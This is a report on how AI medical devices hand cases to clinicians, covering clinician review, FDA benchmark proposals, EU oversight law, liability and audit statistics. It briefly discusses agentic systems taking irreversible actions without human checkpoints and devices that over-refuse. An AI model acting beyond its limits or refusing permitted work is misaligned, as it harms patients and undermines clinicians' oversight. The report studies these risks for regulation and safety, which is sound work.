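On the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, participants who decided before seeing its answer gave the correct final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. The group that decided first had lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the AI, perhaps because they had been told in the instructions that it was 96% accurate. When a device hands a case back, withholding a doubtful prediction may be safer than showing it after the clinician has decided.

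*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proposes a system in which the human makes every decision and the software chooses what information to show. This avoids the question of who decides, but it would save the clinician less time than a device that handles routine cases itself.

### Is clinician review a reliable safeguard?

Supporters of clinician review argue that doctors can notice errors and understand the patient's wider situation. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* adds that patients often want a physician's oversight before they trust an AI. In an international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary.

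Schlicker's experiment supports both sides. When the AI was wrong every time, the participants still classified 58% of the recordings correctly, so they prevented more than half of its errors. But participants who first classified the recordings without help were more accurate before they saw the AI's answers than afterwards. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly. On the first ten recordings, where the AI was 90% accurate, the participants were 81% accurate, so they also introduced errors when the AI was working well.

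In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) argues that relying on clinicians shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The article describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI marks it as highly suspicious. If she follows the AI, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. She has a formal right to override the AI, but she is still under pressure to go along with it, because she would have to document and justify her decision and may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

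*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* argues that a clinician can be formally responsible for checking medical notes drafted by software without being able to spot what they leave out. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) supports human oversight but says in its *Proposed Policy Positions* that "clinician checks output" is not sufficient. AMIA also wants clinical validation, monitoring after release, oversight by the institutions that use a tool, and clear information on its limits.

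Much of this criticism concerns clinicians who check an answer the AI has already given. When a device hands over a case without an answer, the task is more familiar, because the doctor assesses the patient as she would any other. She still needs enough time, the original images or records, and the authority to decide. Under those conditions, clinician review is a reasonable safeguard for the cases a device hands over, although Jabbour's results show that the doctor may not match her usual performance.

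It offers much less protection for the cases the device keeps. A clinician who sees only a few of them can't easily tell that the device's error rate has risen. The sepsis model's poor performance became clear only when researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays together. Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and manufacturers to share responsibility for detecting failures because they can monitor results across many patients.

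## What do regulators ask of escalation?

Neither US nor EU law has a general requirement that AI devices recognise the cases they should not decide. Regulators can still examine handovers when they review a particular product. IDx-DR's label, for example, tells staff what to do when a patient gets no result. The most direct official discussion of escalation is in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper of 18 August 2026 about devices that use language models and similar AI.

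The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away, because the main guidance documents on AI devices came years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper.

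### Two axes of risk

Under the FDA's proposal, the risk of a generative AI function would depend on what it does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The function can range from giving non-directive information, such as a heart disease risk score, to giving information that directs action, such as advice to seek emergency care, then to acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally to acting fully autonomously. The harm can range from limited to severe.

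In the FDA examples that Innolitics gives, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the scale and telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high, although both only give information. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes with ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, which considers how likely and how severe a harm would be. A trigger can make a wrong output less likely to reach a patient, but it doesn't make the errors that get through less severe.

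A device that hands over some of its cases is harder to place on the first axis. ChestLink is an example, although it isn't a generative device. It acts fully autonomously for a patient whose film it clears, no matter how many other films radiologists read. If a manufacturer could claim "supervised" status because its device hands over some cases, the framework would understate the risk of a missed escalation.

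The shift from informing to directing is also gradual. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points to conversations that begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions.

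If directive functions need more evidence, a manufacturer could save money by making its warnings vaguer, because the clearest handover is also the most directive. "Go to the emergency department now" is an instruction, whereas a long list of reasons why people sometimes go there mostly informs the patient. The FDA intends to judge outputs by their substance, which should reduce this incentive, provided its reviewers read whole conversations.

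### Too little escalation and too much

The FDA is considering both under-escalation and over-escalation as safety problems. According to Hall Render, under-escalation may delay needed care, while over-escalation may cause unnecessary care, use up resources, make patients anxious and reduce their trust over time. The FDA raises this mainly for tools that advise people whether to seek care, but the same errors occur in devices that hand decisions to clinicians.

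Suppose 1,000 people consult a triage chatbot and 50 of them need urgent care. One version sends everybody to hospital, missing nobody but causing 950 needless visits. Another sends 100 people, including 45 of the 50, so it misses five and causes 55 needless visits. The first version would score better on a test that counted only under-escalation. On a test that counted both errors, it would score better only if a missed emergency were treated as more than 179 times as bad as a needless visit.

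People may also learn that the first version sends everyone to hospital and stop trusting it. If one in ten ignores it, about five of the 50 urgent patients stay at home, as many as the second version missed.

### S.1, S.3 and A.1

The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how clinicians are examined and licensed. A manufacturer would first run its device through benchmarks, which are large sets of test cases with scoring rules fixed in advance. Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover, three of which concern handovers. The choice of elements would depend on the device's use and risk.

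S.1, "safety-critical recognition and escalation", covers how long a device takes to escalate as a case develops, whether it reassures patients too readily, and both escalation errors. The tests by Zheng and colleagues, in which some danger signs appeared only after the patient's request, resemble what S.1 describes. ChatGPT Health would presumably score lower on S.1 for recommending less urgent care when relatives played down a patient's symptoms.

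Under S.3, which covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians, false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. A device could do well on S.1 and badly on S.3 if it recognised every stroke but quoted a withdrawn dosing guideline with complete certainty. The psychiatric triage chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested would have done badly on both when they confidently missed emergencies.

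A.1 is for agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps using other software. It covers whether the system keeps its plans within safe limits, detects tool errors, and stops for a human before an irreversible action. Such a checkpoint doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a system about to order a clot-dissolving drug would stop every time, even at 99% confidence.

A checkpoint before irreversible actions requires a clinician to approve many correct orders, and the clinician may start approving them without much thought. Somebody also has to decide beforehand which actions are irreversible. A pharmacy can cancel a prescription until the patient collects it, but nobody can undo a bleed in the brain. The checkpoint would be useless if it came after the patient had taken the drug.

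Another element, S.2, tests whether a device stays within its intended scope when users push it to go further. A device that refuses too much would also fail, which would discourage manufacturers from passing S.1 and S.3 by handing every decision back to a clinician.

Manufacturers would benchmark the finished device, not only the language model inside it. This makes sense for escalation because the trigger may be outside the model, like the lock in UpDoc. However, many manufacturers build on another company's model, and Hall Render notes that such models can influence what a device refuses to do. An update by the model's developer could therefore change when the device hands over a case, even if the device manufacturer changes nothing. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such updates, and mentions PCCPs as one way to manage some of them.

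### Clinical confirmation and monitoring

Benchmarks can't show how a device performs with real patients, so the FDA suggests five ways to confirm the results:

- **Retrospective evaluation:** the manufacturer runs the device on information from past patients.
- **Shadow deployment:** the device runs in a live clinic, but staff don't see its outputs or use them in care.
- **Standardised patient interactions:** trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
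- **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge what the device did in real cases.
- **Prospective study:** researchers plan a study in advance and follow new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA doesn't propose a prospective study for every device, which may be reasonable for low-risk functions. But in the first two methods, no clinician receives a case from the device, so these methods can't show what clinicians do with a handover. A device could perform well in shadow deployment even if, in clinical use, it would send the right patients to a queue that nobody reads.

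The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watch for a decline in performance. Innolitics, which prepares FDA applications for manufacturers, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

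The argument works well for common errors. But missed escalations are often rare, and they are among the cases clinicians would not otherwise look at. Suppose one in 400 of the cases a device keeps should have gone to a clinician, and reviewers check 100 randomly chosen kept cases each month. They have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one miss in any month. If the device keeps 10,000 cases a month, it will miss about 25. Monitoring could replace much of the earlier testing only if reviewers looked at many more cases or had some way of finding the doubtful ones.

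Current US rules are less helpful here. According to Lenz, the FDA's binding quality regulation requires new verification after release when a manufacturer changes a device's design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. She thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. She also notes that the FDA has previously suggested that later data could make up for uncertainty at authorisation, but has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

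### What the comments ask for

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the more detailed comments is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber's members include device manufacturers, developers of AI models and health systems, so it represents companies on several sides of the argument.

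The Chamber supports the two axes but thinks they are too vague to use. It wants objective criteria with worked examples, because manufacturers might otherwise describe similar devices differently and FDA reviewers would have no common standard. It argues that the criteria should account for the harm from both under-escalation and over-escalation. It also wants the axes to guide testing and risk management, but not to determine a device's legal class or route to market.

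The Chamber also worries about sharp category boundaries. If a small difference in description brought a much heavier burden, manufacturers would design around the boundary and pay less attention to the actual risk. They would have an incentive to write vaguer warnings, for example.

On autonomy, the Chamber opposes treating a device as riskier simply because patients use it. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is safer than one that tells a patient to change her medicine today. The Chamber would consider whether a human reviews the output before anyone acts on it, how qualified that person is, and how urgent the case is. The FDA is considering a higher risk level for devices used by patients because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable.

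Both points can be right, but a reviewer should count as a safeguard only for the cases the device hands to her. Even in those cases, review removes only part of the risk, as Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with heart sounds showed.

The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks suggests a general, human-like ability. It wants manufacturers to test specific tasks instead, such as recognising when escalation is warranted and responding to new information. Its disagreement with the FDA here is mostly about terminology, because S.1 would test nearly the same thing.

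Some manufacturers have spoken to the press about the paper. MedTech Dive reports that Elad Walach, who runs the imaging company Aidoc, considers guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili, who runs UpDoc, praised the paper and thinks that without FDA leadership, companies would face either a patchwork of rules or a sudden reaction to bad actors. UpDoc already has a cleared product, so clear rules based on existing practice might suit it better than they would a newcomer.

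Outside this consultation, the American Hospital Association (AHA) raised a related gap in an August 2026 letter to the FDA. The agency does not regulate general wellness apps as devices, and its wellness guidance allows them to recommend escalation to a healthcare provider. The AHA asked the FDA to remove the wording that allows this.

An app that sometimes tells people to see a doctor can reassure them when it doesn't, as the missing flags did for the mammogram readers described by Sánchez. If it fails to warn someone with a dangerous heart rhythm, it has missed an escalation, and nobody may have tested how often that happens. But if regulators banned the advice altogether, the maker of an app that detects something worrying would have to leave out the warning or take the app through the process for a medical device. A narrower rule could allow general advice to see a doctor while treating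 an app that assesses a person's own symptoms or readings as a device.

*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the telehealth trade group ATA Action asked for manufacturers to be accountable, for use of PCCPs, and for joint federal and state "sandboxes", where companies can try products under temporary rules. Utah's prescribing pilots already run in a state sandbox. A joint sandbox could settle in advance which authority sets the rules for handing a patient to a physician. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, and fear confusion among regulators.

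The American Medical Association (AMA) asked for oversight that matches the risk and protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. In a statement to a Senate committee, it also urged lawmakers to prioritize physician oversight and to involve physicians from a tool's design through its use, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*. Involving physicians early would help with escalation, since those who will receive the cases know which ones they would want and how many they can handle.

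### Who answers for a wrong output?

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This argument is persuasive for the escalation trigger itself, because a hospital usually can't see how a commercial device calculates its confidence and rarely has enough patients to measure a low miss rate.

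That argument is less persuasive for what happens after the trigger fires, because the hospital knows who is on duty, how long the queue is and whether its scanner matches the one on the label. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA issue brief that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations and that argues each must be accountable for its own part. The FDA asks how manufacturers, clinicians, institutions and others should divide the work of monitoring.

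A division like the AMA's fits escalation fairly well, because it is often possible to identify the step that failed.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The device kept a case it should have handed over | The manufacturer, or the clinic if it used the device outside its label |
| The device handed over the case, but nobody picked it up | The hospital, or the manufacturer if the alert was unclear |
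| The clinician made the wrong decision on a returned case | The clinician, or the hospital if she had no time, records or authority |
| The clinician approved a wrong output from the device | The manufacturer and the clinician |

Most of the dispute is over the last row. A manufacturer can point out that a doctor signed the result, while the doctor can reply that the device misled her. She may also fear the consequences of overruling it, as in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example. The first row should be easier to settle because no clinician saw the case, but a manufacturer could still argue that the hospital agreed to the threshold when it bought the device.

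Under the FDA's proposal, the device's manufacturer would have to show that the finished product is safe and effective, even if another company supplied the language model. The proposal wouldn't settle who must compensate a patient after an error, which courts and state law largely determine in the United States.

The EU's new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured patient will have to show that the device was defective and caused the harm, but won't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts will still have to decide when a missed escalation counts as a defect. Because no device catches every doubtful case, they may ask whether people were entitled to expect the device to catch the case in question.

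### The power to intervene under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets binding requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale. The Act's definition of AI, repeated in guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy". The Act can therefore apply to software that only advises a doctor as well as software that decides by itself.

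Article 14 concerns human oversight. A manufacturer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
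- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The final two items are powers to intervene, and like any override, they depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. Article 14 doesn't require the device to detect the problem first. If a device like ChestLink clears a film and the radiologist never sees it, her right to reverse the result is of little use.

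Article 14 also requires manufacturers to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible. An escalation trigger would be a natural choice, but the article doesn't mention one or limit missed escalations. Because it also doesn't specify how low a model's confidence must be before a case goes to a human, two manufacturers could both follow Shojaei and colleagues' design for prostate scans and hand very different numbers of patients over to clinicians.

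Other parts of the Act come closer to a duty to hand over. A manufacturer must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and take measures against them. If its tests show that a skin device often fails on one type of melanoma, it must address this, and an obvious way is to send those patients to a dermatologist. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. These duties are strongest for failures that a manufacturer can predict. They give less protection to a patient whose case is unlike anything in the training data, because the manufacturer may not have thought of it.

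The Act separately requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It sets no time limit for those people to respond when a device hands over a case.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind medical device manufacturers. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed largely removing the Act's direct requirements for medical devices and relying on the device rules to introduce equivalent ones.

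### What the device rules add

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, first through safe design, then protective measures such as alarms, and finally warnings. They must also limit the danger if a single fault occurs. A device that monitors vital signs needs alarms for situations that could lead to the patient's death or serious deterioration.

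These duties come close to requiring a handover when a treatment device has a loose sensor, because the sensor has failed and the manufacturer must limit the consequences. They apply less clearly when a model is confidently wrong, because every part of the software may be working as designed. The manufacturer must still manage the risk of wrong results, but it might do so by improving average accuracy or narrowing the intended use, without adding a trigger for handover.

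Pharma Deutschland's *Entwurf eines Fragen und Antwortdokuments* (2025), a draft set of questions and answers about the device rules and the AI Act, states that the device rules address the risks of medical software but do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, so the AI Act complements them and manufacturers must apply both. Under the two laws, the manufacturer still decides, subject to outside assessment, whether an escalation trigger is the right way to control a particular risk.

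Technical standards can supply some of the detail. ISO/TS 24971-2 is a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. A technical specification doesn't create a legal duty by itself, but it can influence practice if the bodies that assess devices expect manufacturers to follow it.

The UK is testing its approach through the AI Airlock, an MHRA programme in which manufacturers and regulators work through problems with real products. Delegates at its workshop thought that a change to a product is more significant if it involves a loss of human oversight. On that view, a manufacturer that raised the share of cases its device handles itself from 50% to 80% would need to justify the change, even if the model stayed the same. The view applies only to changes, so it doesn't establish which cases the first version should have handed over.

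## What evidence would show that an escalation trigger works?

A device can be very accurate and still fail the patients who need a human. If a device with no trigger decides 10,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, all of which a clinician would have gotten right, it is 99% accurate but fails all 100 of those patients. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, the model that did best on complete cases still missed about a third of the required escalations.

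### Measuring a trigger on 10,000 cases

Now give the device a trigger that escalates 600 of the 10,000 cases, including 90 of the 100 that need a human.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 9,400 of 10,000 cases | 94% |
| Missed escalation rate | 10 of the 100 cases that needed a human | 10% |
| Needless escalation rate | 510 of the 9,900 cases that didn't | 5.2% |
| Share of escalations that were needed | 90 of 600 | 15% |
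| Missed cases among those the device kept | 10 of 9,400 | 0.11% |

A manufacturer could accurately report that a trigger escalates only 5% of the cases the device could have decided, even if those unnecessary escalations make up 85% of the cases clinicians receive. Readers need both percentages and the number of cases behind them.

The error rate among kept cases is a separate measure because it includes mistakes that a clinician would also have made. If the device got another 30 kept cases wrong and no clinician would have done better, this error rate would be 0.43%, but the number of missed escalations would still be ten.

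Comparing two triggers requires judging how much worse a miss is than a needless handover. Suppose a second trigger escalates 250 cases, 80 of them needed. It misses ten more cases than the first and avoids 340 needless escalations, so the first trigger is better only if a miss is more than 34 times as bad as a needless handover. Zheng and colleagues set this ratio at five to one before the test and later tried others. At one to one, their outside check did worse than the model alone for two of the five models. At three to one and above, it did better for all five. A study that chose its ratio after seeing the results could pick one that favoured either option.

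Catching a case also does little good if the handover comes too late. A hospital can measure the time from when the first warning sign enters the record to when a clinician makes a decision, and also record when the alert is sent and when someone opens it. *Equity at the point of care*, which proposes an audit of AI-supported care in obstetric emergencies, recommends publishing the distribution of waiting times instead of only a pass rate. If 81 of the 90 patients reach a clinician within ten minutes and nine wait overnight, the median wait is still ten minutes or less. If the overnight wait is too long for those nine, the trigger and the staff together have helped at most 81 patients.

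Outcomes after the handover are harder to measure. In *Implementing remote patient monitoring in lung transplant care*, two lung specialists independently reviewed the chart behind every escalation and recorded whether the escalation had led to a faster assessment, an unplanned test or a change of treatment. This method is practical and identifies alerts that didn't change care. But an unnecessary scan also counts as a change in care, so the measure can't show whether patients were better off.

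### Auditing the cases the device kept

The ten missed cases are among the 9,400 that nobody reviews. A hospital that reviews only escalated cases will find 90 that needed a human and may conclude that the trigger missed none.

An audit of an escalation trigger also has to review some of the cases the model did not escalate. If ten of 9,400 such cases should have been escalated, a random sample of 300 has about a 72% chance of including none of them.

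An audit of 300 kept cases that finds none needing a human is weak evidence that the trigger works. If 1% of the kept cases had needed a human, a random sample of 300 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, a limit usually estimated by dividing three by the number of cases audited. But 1% of the 9,400 kept cases is 94 missed cases. If the trigger had caught 90 and missed 94, it would have missed just over half of the patients who needed a human.

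The hospital would have to audit about 3,000 kept cases and find no misses to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, which would mean at most nine missed cases and a missed escalation rate below 10%. This device would probably fail that test, because an audit of 3,000 would find about three of its ten misses. Three misses in 3,000 give an upper limit of about 0.26%, or 24 missed cases in all.

At two minutes a case, 3,000 reviews take 100 hours. A hospital could spread them over a year at 250 a month, but if the manufacturer updated the trigger in July, the reviews from January to June would cover only the old version.

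Reviewers can save time by checking a larger share of the cases where misses are likely. Suppose 400 of the kept cases fell just short of the threshold for escalation, including six of the ten misses. Reviewing all 400 would find those six, whereas a random 400 of all the kept cases would contain 0.4 misses on average. The hospital still needs a random sample of the other 9,000, because they contain the confident errors. If it reviews 300 of those, each one counts as 30 when it estimates the total number of misses. The hospital can't let reviewers pick cases that look interesting, because then nobody knows how many unreviewed cases each one represents.

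The reviewers also shouldn't know which cases the device kept, because they might hurry through them, as radiologists in the PRAIM study may have done with mammograms tagged as normal. Mixing the kept cases with escalated ones would hide which were which.

A hospital can find some misses without reviewers by checking what happened to patients later, as breast screening programs do when they track interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. For example, it could check which of the 9,400 patients came back as emergencies within a month. This would find the most serious misses, but too late to help those patients, and it would overlook anyone who recovered or sought care elsewhere.

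*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* reports a large check of this kind, in which experts regraded images from 4,537 patients at 45 clinical sites. The software had rejected 947 images as impossible to grade for retinopathy, and the experts rejected 596. By the experts' standard, at least 351 of the software's rejections were needless. The totals don't show how many images the software graded when it should have rejected them. At Moga, also in India, a different retinal AI accepted almost everything, so a clinic can't tell from the type of device whether its trigger will reject too many images or too few.

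### Who decides that a case needed a human?

The example depends on knowing which 100 cases need a human. Researchers have to define this before they begin, and several definitions are reasonable. A case might need a human because the device would get it wrong, because a clinician would do better, or because the clinic requires every patient with a certain symptom to see a doctor. If the software grades a badly blurred photograph instead of escalating it, and is right by luck, it has missed an escalation under a rule about image quality but not under a definition based on errors.

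Hindsight is a problem for all of these definitions. A patient who had a stroke the day after a consultation may have shown no sign of it then. Reviewers should therefore see only the information available to the device at the time, and record their judgement before they learn the outcome.

Reviewers make mistakes as well. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the cases where they differed, the AI was right. In an audit of rare events, reviewers' errors can outnumber the real misses. If reviewers wrongly decide that 1% of the cases the model properly kept needed a human, an audit of 3,000 produces about 30 false misses alongside the three real ones. Every apparent miss needs a second, independent review, and so does a sample of the cases the first reviewer passed.

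A majority vote is a common way to resolve disagreements between experts. Researchers used one to test the Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid, now called Canvas Dx, which helps doctors diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to six years. According to Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study*, one specialist assessed each child, and a second reviewed the child's history and a video of the assessment. The first specialist was told not to voice any conclusion on the video. If the two disagreed, a third specialist decided.

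A vote produces one answer per case but hides which cases were close. Publishing results for all cases and for the unanimous ones separately is more informative. Suppose the experts were unanimous about 80 of the 100 cases that needed a human and split over the other 20, and the device caught 78 of the 80 and 12 of the 20. Its missed escalation rate is 10% overall but 2.5% for the clear cases. A device that caught 72 clear cases and 18 disputed ones would have the same overall rate but would be much more worrying, because it would have missed eight clear cases instead of two.

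How a study treats disputed cases can change its conclusion. Zheng and colleagues accepted more than one action in 62 of their 400 episodes. When they excluded such episodes from the comparison, the benefit of their outside check disappeared for the largest model. They say that interpreting the results clinically would require two clinicians to label a subset independently and resolve their disagreements.

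A manufacturer also shouldn't choose its own adjudicators. According to Innolitics, the FDA's 2026 discussion paper proposes that adjudicators be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model, even when the adjudicator is a language model.

### From planted faults to patients

Different studies can supply different measures, and it makes sense to start with the ones that put no patient at risk.

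In a stress test like Zheng and colleagues', researchers add a fault to an ordinary case, such as a missing dose or a late danger sign, so they can attribute any change in the device's action to that fault. They can also test rare dangers without waiting for them to occur. If one case in 100 is an emergency, a clinic would have to collect about 30,000 cases to see 300 emergencies, but a researcher can write 300 and run them in an afternoon. If the device catches all 300, it probably misses fewer than 1% of similar emergencies.

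The 300 have to be independent of each other, though. Zheng and colleagues' main results cover 320 episodes, but these are variations on 32 scenarios, so the researchers sensibly based their statistics on 32. Even a perfect score on 32 independent scenarios would be consistent with a miss rate as high as about 9%. A stress test also can't show how often each fault occurs in a real clinic, or how the device handles a fault that nobody thought to plant.

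Silent running, or shadow deployment, comes next. It shows how many live cases a day the device would hand over and whether it works with the local scanners and patients. It also makes the cases the device would keep easier to check, because a clinician has already decided them all. Experts can focus on the cases where the clinician and the device disagree, plus a random sample of the rest in case both were wrong. But silent running can't measure delays or show whether handovers improve care.

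Simulated handovers can fill part of that gap. Researchers give clinicians written or recorded cases with the exact message the device would send, then compare their decisions with those of clinicians who had no device. The decisions matter more than whether clinicians understand the message. In a simulated test of the autism software, every doctor could explain what "No Result" meant and discussed what they would do next. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians had ticked a statement explaining the AI's deferral but still left out more of the treatments that patients needed.

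Poursoltan and colleagues prefer randomisation, where feasible, to measure the effect on patients. A trial is most useful for measuring what follows the handover, including delays, staff workload and patients' health. It would usually be better to randomise clinics or weeks than individual patients. Otherwise the same doctor would receive cases from both triggers, and needless cases from one could make her less attentive to cases from the other. To compare two triggers' miss rates, it is better to run both silently on the same patients and have experts study the cases where they disagree.

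Such trials have to be large if they measure serious harm. If 10 in 10,000 patients were seriously harmed with one trigger and 5 in 10,000 with the other, a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised clinics rather than individual patients. A trial that measured waiting times could be far smaller. Where randomisation is impossible, a health system can introduce the trigger at different sites on different dates and compare sites that have it with sites still waiting for it.

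Monitoring continues after the device goes into use. *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial* gives a detailed monitoring plan for a chatbot that helps people prepare for a colonoscopy. Clinicians will review a random 10% of sessions each week. If 1% or more of the sessions audited over two weeks contain a major error, such as laxative timing that is off by more than six hours, they will correct the chatbot and review 25% of sessions. Any part of the chatbot that gives advice that could directly injure someone will be suspended immediately.

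Under the plan, a small service would have to respond to a single major error, but its audits could easily miss one. With 200 sessions a week, two weeks of audits cover 40 sessions, so one major error puts the rate at 2.5% and triggers the response. But if the true rate were 1%, the 40 sessions would have only a one-in-three chance of including a major error.

Needless escalations are easier to monitor because staff see them all. In *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System*, technicians dismissed about half of the wearable sensor alerts before the alerts reached a nurse. A rise in that share would be an early sign that something had changed. Technicians can also dismiss an alert that mattered, so an audit should include a sample of dismissed alerts.

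An escalation trigger can appear less accurate because it works. If a device hands a patient over to a doctor early and the doctor prevents her from deteriorating, the record will contain an alert but no deterioration. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that interventions can weaken the link between a model's predictions and later outcomes, even when patients benefit. A hospital that counted all such alerts as false might raise the threshold and lose that benefit.

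### Patient groups and new versions

The device in the example could catch 90% of cases overall while catching 87 of 94 in most of the population and only three of six among patients who speak another language at home. With six cases, chance could explain much of the difference, so a study has to recruit extra patients from small groups or plant extra cases that resemble theirs. The random audit also needs extra cases from small groups, because an audit of 300 will include only about nine from a group that makes up 3% of kept cases.

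Evaluations should also break down time to handover by patient group, because a trigger can fire equally well for every group while some patients wait longer for an interpreter or a specialist.

After an update, the manufacturer can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and find those where the escalation decision changed. Suppose both versions escalate 600 of the 10,000 cases, but the new one no longer escalates 50 that the old one did and escalates 50 others instead. Coverage is still 94%. Experts can review the 100 cases where the decision changed, starting with the 50 that the device no longer escalates. This takes little effort and shows exactly which decisions the update changed, but stored cases may no longer resemble current ones, so a short period of silent running should follow. For a device with a language model, the manufacturer should also repeat the stress tests,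 using newly worded cases that its developers haven't seen.

### How much of this evidence exists?

Very little of this evidence is public. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Of those 34, twelve had posted results, and three had a trial whose main outcome was a patient outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. For 28 of the 34, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patient outcomes. Only nine trials reported any results by patient group, and none reported them by language.

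The analysis probably misses some evidence because it relied on public registries and trial links in FDA summaries, which may leave out unregistered studies and companies' private tests. The 1,357 may also include several versions of one product. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list in October 2026 but only about 1,195 distinct devices. Neither limitation changes the findings much. A more important one for escalation triggers is that Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't record how autonomously each device acts or how closely physicians oversee it, so readers can't tell from their figures how many of the devices hand cases over, or whether any of the trials tested a trigger.

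They propose that manufacturers run studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. That would be a big improvement on current practice. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found sample sizes for fewer than half of them, with a median of 300 patients. But if 1% of patients needed a human, as in the example, even a trial of 2,000 would include only 20 of them. A device that caught all 20 could still have a true missed escalation rate of 14%.

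A few public summaries report how often a device gave no answer. IDx-DR's summary reports no answer for about 4% of patients. EchoGo Heart Failure, which analyses ultrasound scans of the heart, gave no classification for 94 of 1,285 studies (7.3%), according to Innolitics. Innolitics' *EchoGo Amyloidosis (1.0)* reports that a related product for amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart, withheld its answer in 14.0% of cases because of uncertainty. These figures measure coverage, but not whether the devices withheld answers in the right cases.

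The heart failure summary reports that rerunning the software on the same input always gave the same output. In a reproducibility test, which repeated the measurement under changed conditions, agreement was 86.7% for positive results, 76.9% for negative ones and only 45.5% for "no classification". The last figure could represent as few as 11 cases, five of which agreed, so it's very uncertain. If it holds up, whether the software returns a patient's case to the clinician without an answer depends partly on how the measurement happened to go that day.

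The fullest public account is for the autism software. The doctor makes every diagnosis, so the software is an example of selective prediction, not of an autonomous device handing over a decision. All 425 children in the analysis had a specialist diagnosis, whether or not the software gave an answer.

| Software's output | Children with autism | Children without autism |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 |
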